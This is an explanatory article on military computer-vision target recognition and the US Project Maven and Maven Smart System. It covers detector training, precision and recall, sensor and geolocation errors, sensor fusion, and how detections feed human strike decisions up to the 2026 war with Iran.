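# Military use of computer vision to identify targets, and how robust it is

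## What target recognition from images is, and why militaries automated it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds military objects in sensor data and sorts them into classes. The data may come from a video camera on a drone, a satellite, a thermal camera, or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes gathered along a flight path and so works at night and through cloud. According to the book chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the term often covers all military image exploitation, but in the narrow sense it means locating and classifying targets without human help. Much of the work has had the more modest aim of helping a human observer, including most of the ten years of US Army laboratory research that Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*.

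The best documented case is Project Maven, the US Defense Department programme that brought machine-learning image analysis into military intelligence and targeting. Its map-based software, the Maven Smart System (MSS), helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

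### Detection, classification and identification

Detection establishes that an image contains something of interest. Classification determines its type, such as a truck rather than a tank. Identification determines more specifically what it is, such as a known model of rocket launcher in enemy hands.

Each step needs more detail than the last, and in 1958 John Johnson devised criteria for how much (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, 2015). The criteria are expressed as the number of cycles, or pairs of one dark and one light bar, that a sensor can resolve across the target. In a later military version that Leachtenauer reproduces, an observer needs about 1 cycle across a vehicle's shortest dimension for an even chance of detecting it, about 4 to tell a tank from a truck, and 6.4 to name the model. A digital sensor needs at least two pixels per cycle,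 so these figures come to roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. Images from a high-flying drone can therefore show many vehicles without enough detail to tell what any of them is. Johnson's numbers describe human eyes, and a neural network may extract more from the same pixels, but it cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded.

Only identification bears on whether forces may lawfully attack a person or object. The law of armed conflict lets them attack enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and objects that contribute effectively to military action. Recognizing an object as a truck doesn't show that it belongs to the last group, since it may carry rockets or flour. Allen (2017), a policy analyst writing about Maven in its first year, drew a similar distinction between using software to count cars, where the stakes are fairly low, and using the same footage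 to help decide whether a person is taking part in the fighting, where they are higher.

Engineers use "identification" to mean determining a vehicle's model, but the model does not always show which army the vehicle belongs to. When two armies use the same Soviet-designed tank, other intelligence has to establish whose it is.

### Recognition before neural networks

For decades, ATR relied on rules and measurements that engineers designed by hand. Bhanu's 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, reviews methods for detecting a candidate target, separating it from the background, computing features of its shape and assigning it a class.

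*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar radar system that Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts proposed in 1993. A fast first pass marked spots that might hold a target, a closer look removed natural clutter, and a final stage classified what remained. For the first pass, engineers commonly used a constant false alarm rate detector, which measures the brightness around each spot and adjusts its detection threshold to match, so that a field of boulders should not set off more false alarms than a lake.

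The simplest tool for the final stage was a template, a stored picture of a vehicle's signature from one angle. Covering one vehicle at every 5 degrees takes 72 templates, and covering ten vehicles from five heights takes 3,600, none of which shows a turned turret or a camouflage net. Radar makes the problem worse, because even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Engineers therefore looked for features that varied less, such as texture or the layout of bright reflecting points, and fed them to statistical classifiers. Zhou and colleagues credit this approach with large gains under controlled conditions. It still depended on an expert guessing in advance which features would distinguish one vehicle from another.

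The solution came from civilian research. ImageNet is a very large collection of web photographs labeled by hand, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its millions of settings, called weights, came from training, so the network learned which features to look for without people specifying them. Its five best guesses missed the right label on about 15 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

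ATR researchers adopted the same kind of network during the 2010s, and it soon replaced hand-made features. Instead of designing features, people now had to label images, and labelled radar images are especially scarce and expensive.

### How an object detector learns

The ImageNet contest entry gave one label to a whole photograph. An object detector has to handle a frame that may contain forty vehicles or none. For each object it finds, it outputs a class, a confidence score (usually between 0 and 1), and four numbers that define a box around the object.

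Training starts with people, who go through thousands of frames, draw a box around every object of interest and enter its class. The detector then receives a frame without the boxes and produces its own, typically thousands of candidates spread over the image. A formula called the loss measures how far these are from the human labels. In many designs it has three parts:

loss = box error + objectness error + class error

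The box error grows as the predicted box differs more from the one a person drew. The objectness score rates whether any object is present, and its error grows when the score is high on empty ground or low on a real vehicle. The class error penalises mistakes such as calling a truck a tank. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats the process many times over the whole collection.

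No one gives the detector a definition of a truck. It relies on whatever visual patterns distinguished trucks from everything else in the training images, and these may include coincidences, such as the trucks always being on sand.

The detector tends to put several overlapping boxes on one vehicle. A clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates, and then the system removes every box that scores below a threshold chosen by a person. A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that nine out of ten such boxes are right only if someone has compared scores with outcomes on images like those the detector is now processing.

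### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose a drone frame shows five trucks and a detector returns seven boxes. An evaluator counts a box as right if its class is correct and it overlaps a human-drawn box well enough. A common rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. Ranked by confidence, the results might look like this:

| Confidence | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
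|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | truck | 1 of 1 = 100% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 0.90 | truck | 2 of 2 = 100% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| 0.75 | shed | 2 of 3 = 67% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| 0.60 | truck | 3 of 4 = 75% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| 0.45 | rock | 3 of 5 = 60% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| 0.30 | truck | 4 of 6 = 67% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| 0.20 | shadow | 4 of 7 = 57% | 4 of 5 = 80% |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. With the threshold at 0.8, the user sees two correct boxes and misses three trucks. Lowering it to 0.25 adds boxes around two more trucks, but also around a shed and a rock. The detector produces no box for the fifth truck at any threshold. The choice of threshold depends on how the boxes are used, because an analyst who checks every box can tolerate false detections that a commander acting on unchecked boxes cannot.

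Average precision summarizes the ranking in one number. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the precision at each point where a new truck appears in the ranking, counts zero for each truck that never appears, and averages these values: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision scores for all classes. A stricter version also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50 to 95 percent.

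A single mAP can hide poor performance on one type of target. A detector that scores 0.90 on trucks and 0.10 on launchers has the same mAP as one that scores 0.50 on both. Precision depends on how much empty ground the detector searches. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 gives four right boxes and two wrong ones. If the same detector also searches ten frames of bare desert and draws two false boxes in each, recall stays at 80 percent, but precision drops from 67 percent to 15 because 22 of the 26 boxes are now wrong. Test images crowded with vehicles are therefore a poor guide to precision over a wide search area, where targets are few.

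### More video than anyone could watch

The military argued for automation before neural networks made it practical. In its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001), the Department of Defense defended spending on ATR on the grounds that sensor data was growing while the number of people in uniform was shrinking. Drones then made the mismatch far worse. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites an estimate of 327,000 hours of drone video in 2011, or about 37 years of footage, and about 700,000 hours in 2017 for US Central Command alone, which covers the Middle East.

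People had to watch this video, and Allen describes analysts counting cars and individuals on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone collected, and nobody looked at most of the rest. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, watched video from small drones in Baghdad, asked who was analysing it, and learned that no one was. Hiring an extra 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to the case for Maven described in Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

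A working group in the Pentagon's intelligence office began looking for alternatives in October 2016 and toured commercial AI companies, some of which were working on self-driving cars. It concluded that it should look to Silicon Valley rather than the usual defence contractors. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, saw a demonstration in which software put dots on vehicles, and asked for a formal proposal.

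On 26 April 2017 Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team was to automate, or at least assist, the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). To do this, it would organise data labelling, find computing power, and fit algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the project, which began with six people, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led it day to day.

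In his memo, Work asked for "object detection, classification, and alerts", but not identification. Cukor kept to the same limits in public. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he said that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, that the goal was for one analyst to do two or three times as much work, and that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Outside experts had advised the department to start with tasks where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm, and counting objects in video seemed to fit.

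By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the first algorithms, built with help from companies that included Google, were supporting drone missions against ISIS. Allen called the result an incredible success but warned that subtly altered images could fool such models. The special operations troops who first tried the software saw potential but also many false detections. The Modern War Institute puts early accuracy at around 50 percent but doesn't define accuracy. If it means precision, about half of the detections were false.

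### Who runs Maven now

People use "Maven" to mean both the programme and its best-known product. Project Maven includes the computer-vision models that produce detections. The Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir builds, is the software that shows those detections on a map with other data and lets users act on them.

Maven began under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and the intelligence services, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which promotes AI across the Pentagon. According to CSIS, the NGA produced the computer-vision models, while the CDAO paid for the MSS licences and managed the system's text-based functions. The NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* dates the agency's takeover of the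 imagery side to January 2023.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record, which is formally approved and has its own place in the budget, and that the CDAO take over its oversight. Feinberg's memo, as DefenseScoop (2026) quotes it, moves "MSS system administration, oversight, support activities, and related responsibilities" out of the NGA. This wording covers the software but does not mention the models. Later that month the NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), still described the models as the agency's own, telling Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that "NGA Maven" produces millions of detections and has over 30,000 active users. Markham added that military commands reported it had cut the time to find objects of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Most likely, the NGA still makes the models and detections, while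 the CDAO runs the system that displays them.

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Its programmes continue under the new name. It is less clear who heads the MSS programme there. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm the name of the programme's director to Vincent (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026), and the office's website now lists only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy.

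## From sensor data to a labelled detection

A truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked at the edge of a desert town, can illustrate how a sensor's recording becomes a detection on the MSS map.

### What each sensor records

A drone's colour camera records reflected light. Allen compares the video from Maven's first drones to the pictures on Google Earth. The camera's operator has to choose between a wide view and a detailed one. If a frame 1,280 pixels wide covers 640 metres of ground, each pixel spans half a metre, and a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide measures 16 by 5 pixels. Zooming in until the frame covers 64 metres makes the truck 160 pixels long but leaves most of the original area out of view. The camera records little at night and nothing through cloud.

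A satellite covers far more ground. At 30 centimetres per pixel, which is sharp for commercial imagery, the truck measures about 27 by 8 pixels. By Johnson's criteria, that is just enough to tell it from a tank but too little to identify its model. The truck would also fill only about 0.002 percent of an image covering one square kilometre. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 percent of the view, while a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the view of an airport passport camera.

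Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work in darkness and show a warm engine clearly, but they do not capture paint and markings. Around dawn and dusk, a truck's metal and the sand around it can reach the same temperature, and the truck's outline then fades.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and records their echoes. Metal corners return strong echoes and smooth surfaces deflect the pulses away from the sensor, so a truck appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark shadow, with no clear outline.

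With so little information, a detector tends to confuse objects of similar size and shape, such as a shipping container and the back of a truck, which both look like pale rectangles from above.

### Who draws the boxes

Before a detector can find this truck, people have to label thousands of others. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail how workers did this for a public satellite dataset, which the NGA made with the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology. All the labelling took place at one facility. Each worker searched a square kilometre at a time for one broad category, such as trucks, and drew an upright box around every example that was at least about a fifth visible. Workers entered the specific type, such as "cargo truck", if they were sure of it, and "truck" if they were not.

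Three rounds of checking followed. Workers reviewed one another's boxes, and supervisors looked for duplicates and unfinished areas. Then experts, some of them professional imagery analysts, labelled six sample squares from each batch themselves. A batch passed if it contained 95 percent of the objects the experts had found and if 75 percent of its boxes matched theirs. The experts' opinion therefore settled what counted as a truck, though up to a quarter of the boxes in a passing batch could still differ from theirs. It makes sense to be stricter about missed objects than about surplus boxes, because if a worker overlooks a truck, the training program treats that spot as empty ground and penalises the detector for finding the truck.

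*cofga* (2021), which introduces another dataset of overhead pictures, points out that upright boxes also include pixels that don't belong to the object. If the example truck is parked at 45 degrees to the edge of the picture, its box covers 55 square metres, of which the truck occupies 20. The detector also learns from the sand that fills the rest of the box.

Allen reported that Maven's team had 150,000 labelled images in December 2017 and hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The collection later grew to at least 4 million. Image counts are only a rough measure of the labelling work, since the xView dataset has about a million labelled boxes on 1,127 very large images.

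In September 2024 NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. Worldwide spending on data labelling two years earlier was about $800 million, according to a news report excerpted on NGA's AI page. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up founded in 2020, won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Its partners include the defence company BAE Systems and the satellite operator Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, as Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports. The contract also covers text models and office automation, so only part of the money will pay for boxes on Maven's pictures.

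Some of the labelling is moving to software. The NGA wants to turn the observations its analysts routinely record into labels, and it is exploring synthetic labels. Enabled Intelligence has hired the AI company Seekr to build agents that speed up labelling and checking while keeping to a 95 percent accuracy standard, according to Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. The figure comes from the companies themselves, and if it means that 95 labels in 100 are right, a million labels would include 50,000 wrong ones.

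Random labelling errors do less damage than consistent ones. If labellers always mislabel a certain kind of water tanker as a fuel truck, the detector will repeat the mistake with high confidence, and a test scored against labels with the same error will count it as correct. An enemy who gained access to the labels might plant such errors.

### Civilian pictures first, military ones second

Engineers rarely train a military detector from scratch. They start with a network already trained on a large general image collection such as ImageNet, a stage called pre-training. The network's early layers respond to edges, corners and textures, which are useful in almost any photograph. The engineers replace its last layer, which sorts pictures into civilian categories, with one for the classes they want. They then continue training on the labelled military images, usually changing the weights in smaller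 steps. This second stage, called fine-tuning, needs far fewer labels than training from scratch, but it still takes a lot of computing. Maven's team had to build its own clusters of graphics processors because, as Allen put it, traditional IT infrastructure was practically useless for the job.

Satellite pictures are too large for a detector to process whole, so engineers cut them into tiles. Lam and colleagues trained one detector on tiles of 300 by 300 pixels, which reached a mean average precision of 0.15, and another on a mixture of three tile sizes, which reached 0.26. When they added shifted, rotated, noisy and blurred copies of the tiles, a standard way to enlarge a dataset, the score fell back to 0.15. The dataset has over a thousand pickup trucks, yet none of the three detectors scored even 1 percent on them. All three did well on large planes, which mostly stood on plain runways.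 These are weak scores from an early detector, but they suggest that an object's size and background can matter more than the number of labels.

A fine-tuned detector tends to perform worse when conditions differ from those in its training images, a problem known as distribution shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) notes that a model trained on xView's satellite views would probably do poorly on images taken at closer range. The main remedy is to collect new images and retrain the detector.

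Maven was set up to do that quickly. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, sometimes with several companies building rival vision algorithms for the same task. Once, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and the developers adjusted it. Other operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. Probasco rightly calls this justified scepticism, but it depends on someone noticing the errors. Operators can see false boxes on a screen, but if the detector stops finding a truck, nothing on the screen shows them that it was missed.

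### Why radar needs its own models

Pre-training on photographs helps less with SAR. A radar measurement records the returning wave's strength and its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle, while photographs don't record phase. In their survey of fifty years of SAR recognition, Zhou and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology list this mismatch among the main difficulties. Many researchers pre-train on photographs anyway because they have so few labelled radar images.

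Radar images are also hard for both people and software to interpret. A single pixel usually covers many small reflectors whose echoes strengthen or cancel one another, which leaves a grainy pattern called speckle over the whole image. Speckle also carries information about the surface, which filtering can remove. When the top of a tall object is nearer to the radar than its base, the echo from the top arrives first and the object appears to lean towards the sensor. Buildings and trees produce clutter that can mask a vehicle's signature.

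A vehicle's signature changes with the viewing angle, its load and its cover, so images of one type of vehicle vary more and different types become harder to tell apart. This problem also limited template matching, and it is probably the difficulty that matters most for targeting.

More labelled images would help, but labelling them usually takes experts, and even experts overlook faint targets. Simulated images fill some of the gap, but they differ from measured ones, which limits their use. For decades the standard test was MSTAR, an American collection from 1995 with 14,557 pictures of ten types of vehicle. Recent methods score so high on it that it is no longer a good way to compare them. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese dataset from 2026, has 194,324 pictures of 40 types. NGA (2025) describes a shared store of 1.4 million images that government, companies and universities can use to train models.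 Its suppliers include the radar satellite firms Capella, ICEYE and Umbra.

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) model will perform well in the field. Models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes, partly because they have learned correlations that hold only within one dataset. Jamming and deliberate deception can reduce performance further.

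### On the drone or in a data centre

Running a trained model on new data is called inference, and it can happen near the sensor or in a data centre. A data centre can run large models and process many images at once. This capacity matters because a thousand square kilometres of xView-quality imagery comes to about 100,000 tiles when cut into 300-pixel squares. But the data has to reach the data centre first, over a link that may be slow, compressed or jammed.

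A model that runs on board the drone does not need the link. NGA plans to supply vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems. These systems have limited memory, computing power and electricity, so engineers shrink the model, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits or by removing layers. Shrinking a model tends to reduce its accuracy, usually first on small, faint objects.

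The delay between recording and detection is called latency. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the NGA had cut it by 80 percent in a year, but did not give the delay in seconds. The length of the delay matters when the target is moving. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre in one minute, so a correct detection can give a location the truck has already left.

### From pixels to map coordinates

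To attack an object detected in video, a military needs its position on the ground as well as in the frame. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that when Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East, the team paired it with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out an object's coordinates and puts it on a map. Analysts had been doing this by hand, according to a Pentagon general quoted by IBTimes UK.

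The geometry is simple. The drone's navigation system gives its position and height, and the camera mount gives the direction of view. The software extends a line from the camera through the chosen pixel until it meets the ground. Over flat land,

horizontal distance = height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

A small error in the camera's angle causes a larger error in the calculated position when the camera looks sideways. From 3,000 metres up, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the calculated position by about 5 metres if the camera points straight down, and by about 21 metres if it points 30 degrees below the horizon. At that same slant, if the ground is 10 metres higher than the terrain map shows, the position shifts by 17 metres, which can be the width of a street.

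For satellite pictures, software usually corrects the whole image for terrain and camera angle beforehand, so that each pixel has its own coordinates. SAR can show moving objects in the wrong place. It uses an echo's change in frequency to work out its position along the flight path, but a truck's motion also changes the frequency. This shifts the truck's apparent position by roughly its distance from the radar times its speed towards the radar, divided by the radar's own speed. For a satellite 700 kilometres away that travels at 7.5 kilometres a second, a truck approaching at 10 metres a second appears more than 900 metres from where it is.

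Location errors are easy to miss because they don't affect the confidence score. A detector can correctly label a truck even when the coordinates assigned to the truck are those of the house next to it.

### Following the truck from frame to frame

An object detector processes each video frame separately. Following the truck as it drives off therefore requires tracking, which matches the truck from one frame to the next. NGA lists tracking among the tasks of Maven's algorithms.

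In a common method, the tracker uses the truck's recent positions to predict where its box should be in the next frame. It compares the predicted box with the detector's new boxes and gives the truck's number to the new box that overlaps it most. At 30 frames a second, a truck travelling at 15 metres a second moves half a metre between frames, so the match is usually easy. If no box fits, the tracker keeps the number for a short time in case the truck reappears.

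Tracking can fill in a missed detection and discard a box that appears in only one frame. It does little to correct persistent errors, because a shed that looks like a truck in one frame still looks like one in the next.

A tracker can mix up vehicles when its view is blocked. If two white pickups drive under a bridge and come out in the opposite order, the tracker may swap their numbers. Everything analysts observed about one vehicle, including that its passengers fired a rocket, would then be attributed to the other.

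### Combining sensors

US Central Command's version of MSS used 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which draws on Katrina Manson's book about Maven. Whitworth, a targeting specialist for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that a positive identification should rest on several overlapping sources.

Merging them takes two steps. The software, or an analyst, first decides which reports concern the same object, usually because the times and places agree within the expected error. If that error is 20 metres, trucks parked 15 metres apart can easily get mixed up. The second step is to combine the evidence, and probability theory provides a rule for it. Suppose that one in every hundred trucks in the area is a rocket launcher, which makes the odds 1 to 99. Suppose also that a camera model reports "launcher" 20 times as often for real launchers as for other trucks, and that a radar model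 does so 10 times as often. If both report a launcher,

odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 20 × 10 ≈ 2 to 1

That is a probability of about 67 percent, compared with 17 percent from the camera alone. Even when two good detectors agree, there is a one-in-three chance that the truck is not a launcher, because launchers were so rare.

Even the 67 percent holds only if the two models make their mistakes independently. If a truck loaded with steel pipes misleads both, the radar report adds very little and the true figure stays close to 17 percent. The same problem arises when a single report reaches the map by two routes and looks like two reports. An operator has good reason to be more confident when several sources agree, but agreement that comes from a shared error or a duplicated report raises confidence just as much.

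### What large vision-language models have changed

The detectors described so far have a fixed list of classes, and each new class requires labelling and more training. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, reduce the need for this. They turn both pictures and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the contents are alike. A user can type a description, and the model marks the parts of an image whose embeddings are closest to the description's.

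Vantor (2026) demonstrated this on satellite images with Google's Earth AI models, which marked buildings and trees in response to a typed query. An analyst can also submit a picture of one object to find similar objects. In a later post, Vantor (2026) argued that embeddings greatly reduce the need to train a model for every type of object. Kitware's *GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026) presents a similar tool for three-dimensional scenes. Both companies are showing their own products, and buildings and trees are much easier to detect than a launcher under a net. Vantor describes similarity search as a coarse first filter before more reliable models or people check the results.

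The division of labour is also changing. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) describes large providers doing the expensive pre-training and specialists fine-tuning or prompting the result. The NGA appears to have accepted this arrangement. At a conference in May 2026, Markham said that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). A year earlier, according to MeriTalk (2025), Whitworth had said that the agency was starting to train the best industry models on its own reporting. Language models also process the output of the older detectors. CSIS reports that a former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time.

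Labels are still needed, as a labelling contract of up to seven years suggests. Testers have to check the new models against known answers, and open-ended search makes that harder. With 38 fixed classes, a tester can measure precision and recall for each one before anyone relies on the model. But a user who types "truck carrying launch tubes" may be searching for something the model was never tested on, and the boxes it returns look the same as those for tested classes.

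## From a detection to a decision to strike

The example truck now has a box, a label and coordinates on the MSS map, but nobody has decided what to do about it. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked out the next steps in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020 and progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. According to Probasco, the units practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out any they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing.

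### What MSS does and what people decide

CSIS describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user goes through most of these steps on one screen. Together with Probasco's account, they suggest roughly this division of work:

| Step | What MSS does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Draws a yellow box around each detection | An analyst looks at the image and accepts or rejects the label |
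| Nomination | Adds the object to a list of possible targets, with its position and related reports | Targeting staff judge whether it is worth attacking, and how soon |
| Legal check | Shows friendly forces and no-strike sites on the same map | Staff and lawyers judge whether an attack would be lawful and what it would risk |
| Pairing | Ranks the available aircraft and launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel | An operator compares the options and picks one |
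| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes the target data to the firing unit | The crew fires |
| Assessment | Shows footage of the result and stores the findings | Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again |

After accepting the label "truck", an operator still has to determine whether the truck is a lawful target. US rules of engagement usually require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. Most of the evidence for that has to come from other sensors or from intelligence reports.

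A no-strike list records hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. Software can instantly compare the truck's coordinates with the list, but it will miss any site that isn't on it. On the first day of the 2026 war, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab that had once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall appeared between them at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. A record older than the wall would place the school inside the base, and correctly detecting a building there would not reveal the error.

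Staff also estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby. The estimate depends on the weapon, so they may have to repeat it after the pairing step.

In early tests, the software performed worst at pairing. US Central Command tried out an AI recommendation engine in late 2023. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (2024) that people often did better than the software at choosing weapons and deciding what to attack first. By 2026 a recommendation algorithm was a regular part of MSS. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically, but gives no test result for the algorithm's recommendations.

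The Pentagon values having all the steps in one system. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In September, he said MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Fewer transfers mean fewer typing errors and less delay, but each transfer also put the target in front of another person who might have noticed something wrong.

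MSS now connects directly to firing units. At a Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2025, the leader of a rocket-launcher platoon told the Defense Department that data received through Maven let the unit "deploy and shoot faster".

### What the speed figures count

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system passed the tank's details to a Marine missile unit, which hit the target. Brigadier General John Cogbill said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* that the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024 it took less than one minute. Cogbill described the process to MeriTalk as digitally passing possible targets "to a shooter". The figure therefore measures how fast data travels through the system and doesn't show how long anyone spent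 deciding whether the target was lawful.

A better guide to decision time is an estimate that a senior targeting officer gave Katrina Manson for a 2024 article. The officer could decide on about 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. These figures are the officer's estimate of their own work, not results from a timed trial.

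Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. That is a large reduction in staff, even if the figures are rough. But the smaller cell achieved it in exercises, where the organisers know what every practice target is and no civilians live nearby. The figure of 20 also leaves out the people who label the images, train the models and maintain the software.

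Army leaders want to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and nobody checked anyone else's decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Manson also says that the whole system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). Over the 38 days of the campaign against Iran for which the Pentagon has given a total, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, so the supply of processed targets probably did not limit the number of strikes.

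Faster decisions need not be less careful. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding chief, said in 2026 that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If MSS does most of the gathering, a team could examine each target for longer and still finish sooner. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Whether rigour is maintained depends on how commanders use the time they save, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests they plan to spend much of it on more targets.

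### From Somalia to Iran

Maven's first algorithms went to special operations forces fighting al-Shabaab in Somalia and to the campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. The operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Manson's book, as reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). A contractor later helped them find some use for it, and during one live raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. By 2018 more than 60 sites were using Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

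The war in Ukraine was the first large test of MSS. From the spring of 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the results to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a phrase meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was choosing targets. Each point included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location, and Ukrainian forces then decided what to attack. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest.

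On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked seven sites in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg counts more than 85 air strikes, while Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, counts more than 85 targets. Moore told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, though Cukor had said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Central Command had spent a year testing the software in exercises and began using it in operations after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. It also used Maven to look for rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

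Moore's interview is the main public evidence of what AI contributed that night. When asked about it later, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the command kept no record of which targets began as detections, nobody can work out how often those detections were right.

The war with Iran was far larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from MSS. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Neither number shows how many targets computer vision found. Planners can choose and review air bases and missile depots months before a war, and for many of these, MSS may only have matched them with aircraft.

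The number of users has grown quickly too. MSS had more than 20,000 in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had over 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told Harper's outlet, DefenseScoop. But in 2024, only about 2,500 of the roughly 13,000 people with accounts at Central Command logged in at least a few times a week.

### When the model flies with the weapon

MSS depends on working links between the sensor, the operator and the weapon. In Ukraine, jamming often breaks these links. Pilots steer small attack drones by watching their video, which tends to fail in the final approach, when the drone drops low and hills, trees or a jammer on the target block the signal.

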